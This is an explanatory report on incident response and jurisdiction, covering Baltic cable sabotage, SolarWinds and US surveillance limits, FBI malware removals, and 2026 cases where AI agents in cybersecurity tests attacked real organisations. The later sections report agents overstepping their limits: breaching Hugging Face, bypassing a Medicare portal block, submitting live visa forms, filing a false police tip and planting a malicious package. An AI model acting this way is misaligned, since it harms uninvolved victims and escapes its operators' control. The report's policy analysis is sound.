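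The court sentenced the captain to three and a half years in prison and the boatswain to two years and ten months, and ordered them to pay about €1.9 million in compensation. PortNews' *Finnish court jails Russian captain and Azerbaijani bosun for Baltic cable damage* reports that the ship kept moving for about two hours after Finnish authorities first contacted it. Perälä's (2026) *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta Suomenlahden kaapelirikoista* explains that the court accepted jurisdiction because the crimes were intentional and their consequences appeared in Finland. The year before, the same court had found no exception in the treaty for intentional crimes.

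The evidence about the anchor was also stronger than in the *Eagle S* case, where the fastenings had failed. The *Fitburg*'s locking mechanism worked, its anchor had been up when the ship left port, and the court found that the anchor went down while the ship was still in Russian waters. Both men deny wrongdoing, and the judgment is not final. The captain plans to appeal, and if the Supreme Court takes up the *Eagle S* case, its interpretation of the treaty could affect this case too.

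### Accident, crime or attack

If a cable breaks by accident, transport inspectors, insurers and the flag state handle the case. If someone broke it on purpose or through gross neglect, police and prosecutors handle it. If a foreign government ordered it, the armed forces, the intelligence services and the foreign ministry take over, perhaps with allies. To tell these cases apart, investigators need to know what the crew knew and intended, whether a government gave an order, and whether equipment failed, for example because a pin had corroded. They can look for this evidence only after somebody has stopped the ship.

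Governments have therefore had to choose which agency leads before they know what caused the damage. Finland treated the *Eagle S* as a crime scene from the first night. That was probably the best choice available, because police can board, question people and preserve evidence, which is useful whether the cause turns out to be a rusty fastening or a foreign intelligence service. Using force first would have been harder to reverse. But a police response reaches only as far as the ship's officers. If someone in Moscow had given the order, a Finnish indictment would have had little effect on him.

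In this case there may have been no such person. Officials from several countries around the Baltic and North Seas told Martin that their governments were increasingly confident that the cable breaks were accidents and that the Kremlin had not directed them. Swedish investigators reached the same conclusion about a different ship in February 2025, and *The difficulty of bringing criminal cases for submarine cable damage* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) considers negligence and poor maintenance the more likely explanation in the *Eagle S* case. Ships' anchors have long broken cables by accident, and badly maintained tankers do so more often.

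A court found in the *Fitburg* case that two seamen damaged cables intentionally, which makes it harder to explain every case as an accident. The finding does not establish that any government was behind them. A crew's conduct can also begin as carelessness and become criminal later the same day, which is roughly how the Court of Appeal saw the *Eagle S* case. The distinction changes little for the cables' owners, since EstLink 2 was out of service for about six months and would have taken as long to repair if the Russian navy had cut it.

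## Foreign hackers working from American servers

Finnish officials suspected the *Eagle S* before they had the power to board it. American agencies often struggle to detect foreign hackers in American networks in the first place, because the NSA, which has the best view of hackers abroad, generally cannot monitor what they do on computers inside the United States. Foreign governments know this, so their hackers rent a server in an American data centre, sometimes with a stolen credit card, or take over somebody else's, and work from there.

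Inside the United States, the NSA may monitor only the military's own networks. The FBI may search other American computers, but it needs legal authority for each target. Lawfare's *Cybersecurity, the ECPA, Carpenter, and Government Transparency* explains that investigators need a subpoena, court order or warrant to compel a communications company to hand over data, and usually have to connect the request to a criminal investigation. They may not monitor private networks generally to look for intrusions. An intelligence warrant under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 requires probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and a server rented under a false name offers little evidence of that.

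### The SolarWinds intrusion

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose software helps organisations manage their computer networks. Hackers got into its systems in 2019 and added a secret way in, called a backdoor, to updates that customers began installing in March 2020. Senator Jack Reed later said this left about 18,000 organisations vulnerable. The hackers went further into only a small share of them, which the White House put at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies in February 2021. Two months later the government formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR.

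FireEye, a California cybersecurity company, discovered the intrusion before any government agency did. On 8 December 2020 it announced that hackers had stolen the tools it used to test its clients' defences. It then traced the break-in to the SolarWinds update and published that finding on 13 December. By then, customers had been installing the backdoor for about nine months.

The hackers leased American servers from Amazon's cloud business and used them to send commands and collect stolen data. Traffic between two American computers attracts less suspicion than traffic to Russia, according to journalist Kim Zetter's *Mind the Gap*, published in Zero Day.

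### What the NSA could not see

General Paul Nakasone, who ran both the NSA and Cyber Command, the military headquarters for operations in computer networks, testified to senators on 25 March 2021. After September 2001, critics accused US agencies of failing to connect the dots. Nakasone said the problem now was that "we can't see all of the dots", according to the transcript in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on United States Special Operations Command* (2021). Hackers could rent an American server, use it and abandon it before a civilian agency obtained a warrant. He said companies also had legal reasons to keep quiet about break-ins, although a 2015 law gave them some protection when they shared information.

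Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel, gave Zetter a more precise example. The NSA sees a large amount of data leave an American computer for one in Europe, followed by a similar flow from the European computer to St Petersburg. The agency may suspect that Russia is stealing American secrets, but it cannot prove this and has to pass the matter to the FBI or CISA. An FBI agent's request for an intelligence warrant then goes through a supervisor and the bureau's lawyers before it reaches the surveillance court. The process takes several days, and by then the hackers may have wiped the server and moved on.

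Gerstell wanted Congress to let an agency examine a single suspicious machine without a warrant, perhaps for up to 72 hours. The agency could use what it found only to decide whether foreign hackers were using the machine, and would have to delete the data after a fixed time. He thought the FBI or the Department of Homeland Security could do this instead of the NSA.

Some senators were ready to go further, and Kirsten Gillibrand offered to help Nakasone get the powers he needed. But in April he said that he was "not seeking legal authorities" for either of his organisations, according to SC Magazine's *Should NSA monitor your networks*. The White House also had no plans to ask for new surveillance powers and preferred to persuade companies to share more.

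### The case against watching more

Opponents replied that the government had missed the hackers on networks it was already allowed to watch. Senator Ron Wyden said that officials could inspect all traffic entering and leaving federal agencies, "and yet the hacking of nine federal agencies somehow went unnoticed" (Nextgov's *Nakasone deflects senators' invitations to seek domestic spying powers* (2021)). He was apparently referring to Einstein, the system that monitors civilian agencies' internet connections. Einstein mainly looked for signs of known threats, and this backdoor was new.

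Wyden also asked why the FBI's emergency powers were inadequate. The 1978 law lets the bureau start surveillance immediately and apply for a warrant within seven days, which seems to remove most of the delay. Gerstell answered that the emergency power still requires probable cause about who the target is, which investigators rarely have before they look inside the server. An expert on the surveillance court told Zetter that Gerstell wanted to avoid exactly this safeguard. The two disagreed about whether the requirement is worth the delay.

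Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, worried that the suspicious machine might belong to a presidential campaign, and the government would then be monitoring a candidate by mistake. He preferred to drive foreign hackers out of American data centres by making cloud companies verify their foreign customers, as an executive order of January 2021 proposed. The hackers would then have to use servers abroad, which the NSA can break into without a warrant. But smaller companies found the idea burdensome, and it would not stop hackers who take over a verified customer's server.

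The SolarWinds hack is a weak argument for wider domestic monitoring. A faster warrant helps only when someone already suspects a particular machine. The Daily Beast noted that Nakasone did not claim the NSA had spotted the operation abroad before it reached American networks. The gap Gerstell describes is real but narrower than "blind spot" suggests. It covers cases in which an agency has noticed a suspicious American server but cannot yet show who is using it.

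Outsiders cannot judge how often that happens. The government can also buy some internet traffic records from private data brokers, which might let it see part of what it is not allowed to monitor directly. Lawfare argues that officials should explain how they interpret their existing powers before Congress considers new ones.

### Who does what after a break-in

Once someone has found an intruder, the rules are clearer. President Obama set them out in July 2016 in the White House's *Presidential Policy Directive -- United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), usually called PPD-41. It divides the work on serious incidents among three lead agencies:

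- The FBI leads on the threat. It investigates who broke in, collects evidence and tries to stop them.
- The Department of Homeland Security leads on helping the victim remove the hackers and warning others at risk. CISA, which Congress created within the department in 2018, now does this.
- The office of the Director of National Intelligence leads on bringing together what the intelligence agencies know.

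If foreign hackers break into a chain of hospitals, the FBI looks for the hackers while CISA helps the hospitals. These aims can conflict, because the hospitals want the hackers out immediately and investigators might learn more by watching them for another week. For significant incidents, the directive provides a coordination group where the agencies can settle such conflicts, but they keep their separate powers. The government set up such a group for the SolarWinds breach within days of FireEye's announcement.

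PPD-41 still appears to be in force in late 2026. CISA's draft *National Cyber Incident Response Plan*, published in December 2024, was based on it. When President Trump later ordered a review of policies for protecting critical infrastructure, he left the directive out, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Aims to Streamline Critical Infrastructure Resilience*. No public order seems to have replaced it. The directive's three roles depend on agencies that have changed a good deal. The White House replaced its national cyber director in November 2026 while the nominee to run CISA was still waiting for confirmation, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*.

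### Spies and soldiers abroad

Outside the United States, a second boundary separates intelligence work from military operations. Officials often call the two sets of powers Title 50 and Title 10, respectively, after the parts of the US Code that contain much of the relevant law. The NSA enters a foreign network mainly to learn what is there and wants to stay unnoticed, while Cyber Command may enter the same network to disable it. Nakasone told senators that Cyber Command had carried out more than two dozen operations against foreign threats to the 2020 election.

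Approval and oversight also differ. A covert action, meaning an operation to influence events abroad while hiding the American role, requires a written finding by the president and a report to the congressional intelligence committees. Traditional military activities are exempt from those rules. In 2018 Congress declared that secret military operations in cyberspace count as traditional military activities, so Cyber Command does not need a finding for each one. It reports to the armed services committees instead.

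One agency may want to collect intelligence from a server that another wants to shut down. In 2008 American military specialists shut down an online forum that the CIA and Saudi Arabia had set up to monitor extremists, the Washington Post reported in 2010. Commanders believed that fighters were using the forum to plan attacks on American troops in Iraq, but the CIA objected to losing the intelligence. The operation also accidentally disrupted more than 300 servers in Saudi Arabia, Germany and Texas. One general leads both the NSA and Cyber Command, which makes such disputes between them easier to settle, but this arrangement would not have settled the dispute with the CIA.

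Neither set of powers gives the NSA or Cyber Command general authority over private servers in America. Nakasone told the senators that his responsibilities were "rightly outside of the country".

### Removing malicious software by court order

The FBI has no general power to monitor networks inside the United States, so it asks judges for warrants to enter computers that hackers have already broken into and remove what the hackers left behind. A change to the federal rules of criminal procedure in December 2016 made getting them easier by allowing one judge to issue a warrant covering hacked computers in five or more judicial districts.

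Early in 2021 hackers, some of them working for China, broke into thousands of email servers running Microsoft Exchange and left small programs that let them return. Microsoft released fixes in March, and the FBI and CISA published instructions, but hundreds of servers in the United States still had the programs at the end of the month. On 9 April a court authorised the FBI to remove those left by one group, The Washington Times (2021) reported. Four days later the FBI used the hackers' passwords to command the programs to delete themselves, after taking copies as evidence.

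The FBI did not fix the flaw that had let the hackers in or look for other malware on the same machines (The Record's *FBI operation removed web shells from hacked Exchange servers across the US*). An owner who did nothing afterwards could be hacked again, and might still have had another intruder on the server.

The NSA helped the FBI with a second operation, called Masquerade. Russian military intelligence had taken over home and small-office routers and changed their settings to collect users' passwords. By December 2025 the campaign had affected more than 18,000 routers worldwide. In April 2026 the FBI, with a court's permission and further help from foreign agencies, restored the proper settings on routers in the United States. iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies* puts their number in the thousands.

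Officials had tested the commands beforehand and said the commands did not collect the content of users' communications. An owner could undo the FBI's changes by resetting the router. But the FBI had accessed and changed routers belonging to people it did not suspect of any wrongdoing, without telling them first. The intrusion on privacy seems small compared with leaving Russian intelligence in control of the routers, provided that future warrants are as narrow as these.

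The method works against ordinary criminals too. In November 2026, American and foreign authorities removed a program called Gootloader from more than 100 servers. Criminals had used it to open computers to ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay. The Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) estimates that the program had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018, and that ransomware attacks using it had cost 44 American victims about $28.8 million.

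These operations are successful hand-offs. Foreign intelligence or a private company's research helps identify the hackers' tools, and the FBI uses a warrant to reach the computers in the United States. The NSA gains no new power over domestic networks. But removal comes late because investigators must first find the malicious software and learn how to remove it safely. The Russians had been exploiting such routers since at least 2024.

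### Volt Typhoon, Salt Typhoon and a hacking company

Removing malware also does little to stop a government from trying again. In January 2024 the FBI announced that it had removed malware from hundreds of American routers that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, used to hide where its attacks came from. The following month CISA, the NSA and the FBI warned that the group had gained access to communications, energy, transport and water companies, and had kept it for at least five years in some cases. They believed it was preparing to disrupt those services in a crisis or war. Cleaning the routers did not remove the hackers from the companies' networks. That November security researchers reported that Volt Typhoon was rebuilding its network of hacked routers.

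Salt Typhoon, another Chinese group, hacked telephone companies. By the end of 2024 the White House had counted nine American companies among the victims. The hackers took large numbers of call records and listened to some calls involving senior political figures. They also got into systems that phone companies use to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. In August 2025 the FBI said the campaign had affected at least 200 American organisations.

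Responsibility for countering both campaigns is divided among several agencies. The NSA can follow the groups abroad, the FBI can investigate them at home, and CISA can advise the companies they have hacked. CISA can order most civilian federal agencies to secure their networks, but a phone company can decline its advice. Private companies therefore have to do much of the work of removing the hackers and pay for it themselves.

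Hackers were still using American computers as cover in 2026. On 26 August the Justice Department (2026) announced that it had seized internet domains used by QTFY, a group of hackers employed by a technology company in Nanjing. The group's victims included NASA, the Federal Reserve, the Senate and the Justice Department. According to NDTV's *US Says Chinese Hackers Broke Into NASA, Senate In Big Security Breach*, QTFY sold its services to China's Ministry of State Security and to its armed forces. It attacked through leased servers and thousands of hacked devices, some of them close to the target network.

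The department says losing the domains made QTFY's two hacking platforms unusable, because both needed the domains to communicate. The seizure did not put the hackers in prison, and nothing obvious prevents them from registering new domains and building new platforms.

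## The AI agent breaches of 2026 and who investigated them

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, disclosed a break-in. Five days later OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced that its own software was responsible. The intruders were AI agents, programs that use an AI model to work through a task step by step with tools such as a web browser. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. The break-in was not carried out for a government or for money, unlike the work of the hackers whose tools the FBI had been deleting from American computers.

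Anthropic, Google and Meta then disclosed their own incidents. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 disclosed incidents between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. The executive thinks the real number is above 80, but that estimate is harder to check.

No authority can investigate such a break-in until someone has noticed it, worked out whose agent was responsible and reported it. In most of these cases, that took months.

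### Hugging Face finds an intruder

OpenAI had two early warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted its security staff to odd activity in the research systems. They traced it to agents taking a cybersecurity test, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. After a second alert on 5 July, security staff took a compromised internal server offline, but the tests resumed two days later. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI concedes that some early signals could, in hindsight, have triggered a faster response.

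The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face noticed within days, without OpenAI's help. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack that an autonomous AI system had carried out from start to finish, but the company did not know whose system it was. It had already reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

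OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. After another alert on 19 July, OpenAI's staff checked their own systems again, and the next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, two of which it had already replaced because of the break-in. The companies then realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed it publicly on 21 July and also informed the FBI, according to The Next Web's *UK regulator says it is watching rogue AI agents*.

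OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse what the agents had done. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July. Those dates exclude early alerts and everything the company did after the break-in, so the public record of what its staff knew, and when, comes mostly from OpenAI.

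### Eighty-four days to Canberra

On 18 June an OpenAI agent was looking up figures on public medical spending in Australia. The statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, blocked its access to some information, and the agent got around the block. It opened non-public files and wrote other files to an internal server, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*. The government and OpenAI say there is no evidence that it saw patients' records.

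Nobody in the Australian government noticed the activity before OpenAI found it in August, during a wider review begun partly because of Hugging Face. OpenAI told the government on 10 September. Five days later Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, reported it to the cyber security centre of the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence agency. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September, Australian time. The government was therefore responsible for some of the delay, and *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) draws on emails and texts that show delays and worries within it.

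Albanese raised OpenAI's part of the delay with its chief executive, Sam Altman. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he also said investigators would ask why government systems had failed to detect the breach. The Signals Directorate is helping with a forensic investigation, and a separate taskforce is reviewing whether the government's procedures suit incidents involving AI.

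Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles as calling the impact "relatively minor". The agent also visited three other Australian government websites, but appeared to have used public information there in a normal way. The minister for government services asked for the data on the old portal to be moved to a better-protected one.

Australia's signals intelligence agency runs the national cyber security centre, so the case did not need the kind of handover between foreign and domestic agencies that slows US agencies. This arrangement was of little help while the case went undetected.

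### Anthropic searches its records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to check its own tests. Anthropic began the check on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. By the next day it had found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, in the earliest cases in April. It told the organisations on 27 July and published an account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on 30 July. The two organisations it could reach at first had not noticed the break-ins. In the most serious case, the model had got into a database holding several hundred rows of a company's working data.

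In August, a wider search by Anthropic found a fourth case, which had happened in January, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic says the search found nothing else of similar or worse severity. That claim depends partly on Claude's review of the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged.

In October Anthropic disclosed some milder incidents. On 8 October it told the State Department that a Claude model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's live website. The forms were incomplete, nobody processed them, and the model did not hack the department's systems. Anthropic also described a similar case, without naming the agency, in which a model could not use a practice version of a government form, so it found and submitted the real one.

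Accounts differ on when the visa applications arrived. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ*, drawing on the Washington Post, reports one in May 2026 and 19 in August 2026. MeriTalk, a site that covers government technology, gives the same months, citing the New York Times. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) puts the 19 in August 2025. The 2026 date has better support. It is also more awkward for Anthropic, because the company's review of past tests was already under way by then.

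Anthropic and the Philadelphia police have both confirmed that an Anthropic model sent a false tip through the police department's website for unsolved murders. Sergeant Eric Gripp, a police spokesman, said in a statement that the model sent it at 11.27 pm on 18 July. Anthropic discovered this on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. A filter had marked the tip as spam, so homicide detectives never saw it.

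The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's own report, which identifies the model that sent the false tip as Claude Haiku 4.5. The model was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data or buying anything, but not submitting forms. It wrote that it had seen someone "matching the description" near the scene. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting this "unacceptable". The tip could have wasted the time of detectives investigating a real murder, though it did not involve a break-in.

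### How long the victims waited

Much less is public about the Google case. One of the company's Gemini models broke into three companies in May, and TechRadar's contributor says Google took about four months to confirm it. That figure does not show when the companies themselves found out.

| Incident | Date of the agent's action | Operator found out | Operator told the victim | Days from action to notice |
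|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 9 from the first break-in |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September | 84 |
| Anthropic, first three organisations | April at the earliest | 24 July | From 27 July | 88 to 117 for the earliest |
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | August | August or later | More than 180 |
| Anthropic, visa forms | May and August (year of the 19 August forms disputed) | By 8 October | 8 October | 130 to 160 for the May form |
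| Anthropic, Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 81 |
| Google, three companies | May | Unclear | Unclear | About four months to public confirmation |

Where the dates are known, the operators were unaware of the incidents for most of the delay. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip and nine more to tell the police. It took months to find the break-ins at its first three victims, then three days to start telling them. OpenAI was slower to pass on what it had found in Australia. It knew for at least ten days, and perhaps as many as 40, before it told the government, though even 40 days is less than half of the 84-day delay.

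Many of these discoveries also go back to Hugging Face, whose disclosure helped OpenAI identify its own agents. OpenAI's announcement then prompted Anthropic to start searching, and OpenAI later found the Medicare breach during a review. If Hugging Face had missed the intruders, some of the other victims might still not know they had been breached.

Automatic defences stopped some of the agents' work. PyPI, a public library of software, removed a malicious package about an hour after a Claude model published it there, though 15 systems had already run it. But nobody learns from a spam filter or a malware scanner that an AI company's test has gone wrong. Late notice also puts evidence at risk, because organisations typically keep their access logs for 90 days, as TechRadar's contributor points out, and Australia heard on day 84.

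### The operators could still stop the agents

None of these agents was a self-sustaining rogue AI, meaning one that keeps copies of itself running on computers outside its operator's control and obtains the money or computing power to continue. The operators could stop the agents and did so once they knew what was happening. OpenAI began shutting down the test on 20 July and had stopped all training and use of the main model involved by 25 July. It found one more version from the same family and shut it down on 29 July. Anthropic says Claude did not copy itself out of the test systems in any of the company's first three incidents.

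Some of the behaviour came close to that. At Hugging Face, the agents left a program on the victim's servers that fetched new commands every five seconds, although OpenAI could switch off the models giving the commands. The Claude model that published the malicious package tried several ways to get money for a phone number, and all of them failed. It needed the number to open an account for its test, and there is no sign that it was trying to keep itself running.

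An operator's ability to stop an agent is of limited help until somebody decides to stop it. OpenAI, for example, could have stopped its test on 27 June.

### What the authorities said they were looking for

The FBI has an obvious claim to investigate an intrusion on American servers, but it has announced no investigation, even though Hugging Face's complaint and OpenAI's own notice were both available to investigators. Questioned by Senator Josh Hawley at a hearing, Director Kash Patel called the problem "the new frontier". He said the bureau needed to pursue people who created such models "for the specific purpose and with the intention to commit a criminal act", but could not punish someone who lawfully built a model that a criminal later altered. The Los Angeles Times published the exchange in an Associated Press report, *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?*

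Patel described two cases, one in which the maker is a criminal and one in which someone else is. At Hugging Face there was apparently no criminal. Patel's answer was about where to spend the bureau's resources and may not be settled policy, but if the FBI follows it, none of the known breaches would qualify. Attorney General Todd Blanche left more room for investigations, saying the Justice Department had no plans to regulate AI but would investigate anyone associated with it who broke criminal law.

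PPD-41, the 2016 directive on cyber incidents, is also an awkward fit for these cases. It makes the FBI responsible for finding out who broke in, which the companies have already admitted. The remaining questions, whether the companies' testing was careless and whether they told the victims soon enough, are closer to a safety regulator's work than a detective's.

Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened a congressional investigation into the breaches. On 30 September, an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that this inquiry had started before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so the breaches cannot have prompted it.

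The visa forms drew the attention of the Super Intelligence Force, a presidential task force formed on 4 October. It described Anthropic's incidents as unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems. It also told companies that notifying and repairing were "not optional", but named no penalty for refusing. Its head, Jay Clayton, said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible", but did not say under which law.

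Abroad, the European Union opened talks with OpenAI and Anthropic and said that high-risk systems needed monitoring. The EU has new powers to enforce its AI law but only a small team to use them. A British regulator said it was monitoring developments, which The Next Web reads as a sign of attention rather than action. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, reported an incident during its own testing of Claude Mythos 5, so a public body that might help investigate such events can also be the operator in one.

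Australia's response came closest of all these to an ordinary investigation of a break-in. The Australian government was the victim, so it did not have to decide whether the matter was a crime before sending in forensic specialists.

### Hacking without a hacker

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punishes people who knowingly access a computer without authorisation, and several of its offences depend on what the accused knew or intended. OpenAI's staff apparently did not know that their agents were inside Hugging Face, and a court cannot convict an agent. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, thinks it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say that the companies meant any of this to happen. Even if an agent could be said to act intentionally, he expects prosecutors to struggle to attribute that intention to the company.

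The tests complicate this a little, because the companies did tell their agents to break into something. Anthropic told its models to attack a fictional target, and they attacked real ones. But telling a model to attack a fictional company is very different from knowing that it is attacking a real one.

Michael Zweiback, who used to run the cybercrime section of the federal prosecutor's office in Los Angeles, thinks the Justice Department has laws it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly. If an escaped agent did substantial damage, prosecutors would have to decide whether to make an example of its maker. The hacking statute supports this idea only in part, because its offence of recklessly causing damage applies only where the access that caused the damage was intentional. The argument will probably get stronger over time, since a company that has read about Hugging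 Face will find it harder to claim that it could not have foreseen the next escape.

People who think existing law is adequate usually have civil law in mind, where negligence claims do not require proof of intent. Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compares the companies to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked, not wanting the tiger to hurt anybody but knowing that it could. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, has said he strongly believes there was "no malicious intent" at OpenAI. A lack of malicious intent would help OpenAI against a prosecutor but would help little in a negligence case, where a plaintiff could point to the alerts of 27 June and 5 July.

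Consumer law also lets the FTC act against unfair or deceptive business practices even if the company meant no harm, for instance if it misled customers about how safely it tests its products. However, Hugging Face, the Medicare portal and the Philadelphia police were not harmed as customers of an AI company. The FTC would have to show that consumers were harmed or misled, and it is unclear how far these breaches harmed or misled them.

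Negligence law therefore seems to fit a careless test better than hacking law does, but it has two weaknesses as the main safeguard. Victims cannot sue over a break-in they don't know about, and several of these victims learned of theirs only because the operator told them. Most of the known damage was also small, so compensation might cost a large AI company very little. The first lawsuit over Hugging Face came from a non-profit group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, and OpenAI calls it "completely without merit". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has told lawmakers that he opposes the liability exemption he says AI companies are asking for.

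### What Europe requires companies to report

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to one regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, but whether it had to is disputed. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the office without undue delay. But the Act's definition of the term was written for finished AI products and covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment.

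*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, from the legal research institute LawAI, finds that only one of these categories, harm to property, might apply to Hugging Face. "Property" here seems to mean physical objects, and the agents damaged none, so the Act, read literally, may not have required a report.

The Commission reads the duty more broadly. Its guidelines count serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents, such as a model copying itself out of a secure system. LawAI infers that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. A code of practice that OpenAI has signed also calls for a report when a company's model contributes to a serious breach, even indirectly. Neither the guidelines nor the code binds a court, and the code is voluntary.

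It is also unclear which models the Act covers. It essentially applies to models on the European market, but the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, and OpenAI had released it on 9 July, two days before the agents got into Hugging Face. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brought the whole incident within the Act, including the internal model's part. The case for a duty to report would have been much weaker if only the internal model had been involved.

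LawAI's reading fits the rule's purpose, which is to warn regulators about dangerous models. But a company that did not want to report an incident could still defend the narrow reading, because it follows the definition that Parliament and the member states passed. OpenAI's record suggests that this doubt matters. In May its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report that incident to the AI Office, and it has not said whether it reported the Medicare breach.

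LawAI wants the Commission to say clearly that attacks by a model count, and to consider protecting companies that report, as aviation regulators do, to encourage them to share what they already know. For California, whose reporting law mostly applies only after someone has died or been injured, LawAI also recommends a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. This would address the longer part of the delay in Philadelphia, where Anthropic had nothing to report for 72 days because it had not looked.

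## Who is responsible for AI incidents as of late 2026

US federal law does not appear to require an AI company to report that one of its agents has escaped its limits. On 9 October 2026, a presidential task force told companies to report such incidents, but a week later three agencies published guidance that made most of the reporting voluntary. Companies can now choose which of several federal offices to report to, but few of those offices could do much in response.

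### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on social media on 4 October, five days after six technology companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. On the day of the accord he had also ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows. The Force coordinates federal work on AI and reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Trump's post did not mention any powers, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*

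Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former SEC chair, chairs the Super Intelligence Force. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth among the other members. The outside participants include Condoleezza Rice, who was national security adviser in 2001. Her deputy told the 9/11 Commission that neither of them had thought at the time that coordinating domestic agencies was their job.

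*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force adopted its charter at its first meeting, on 15 October, which started a 120-day period. The Force must give Trump a report on AI risks by the end of that period, on 12 February 2027. However, the White House's account of the meeting also described the Force itself as established for 120 days, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. If so, companies may need to contact someone else in the spring.

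Three committees divide the work. Michael's covers reporting and response, Kupor's covers critical infrastructure, and Ferguson's covers law enforcement and responsibility. Michael is to develop what the White House called "early warnings and systemized notifications" of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards), according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Attendees did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

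The charter reportedly has the Force examine whether AI companies should have a legal duty to notify the government, so the Force presumably does not think the law already requires this. Yet on 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa forms and other incidents, the Force called notification and repair "a critical national security obligation" and told companies to cooperate with federal and state police. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) printed the full statement, which cited no statute.

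The government can still pressure a company without a reporting law. Earlier in 2026, the Commerce Department used an export ban to make Anthropic withdraw two models, though they later returned, according to Gold's CNN report *'It feels like early COVID'*. Companies that remember this may prefer to cooperate. But such pressure works best on incidents the government already knows about, and the operators themselves took months to notice most of the 2026 breaches.

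### What counts as a control incident

NIST, NSA and CISA published the guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), on 16 October. NIST, the US government's standards institute, contributed through CAISSI, a centre that tests advanced AI and was called CAISI until the autumn. The ten practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

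The agencies define a control incident as an event in which an agent takes significant actions nobody instructed and breaks the policies, controls or security measures that its operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in charge. Those limits can be "explicit or implicit". If only written rules counted, Anthropic could have argued that its model broke none when it sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police, because its instructions had not ruled out submitting forms. The agencies define a near-miss as an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable risk of one.

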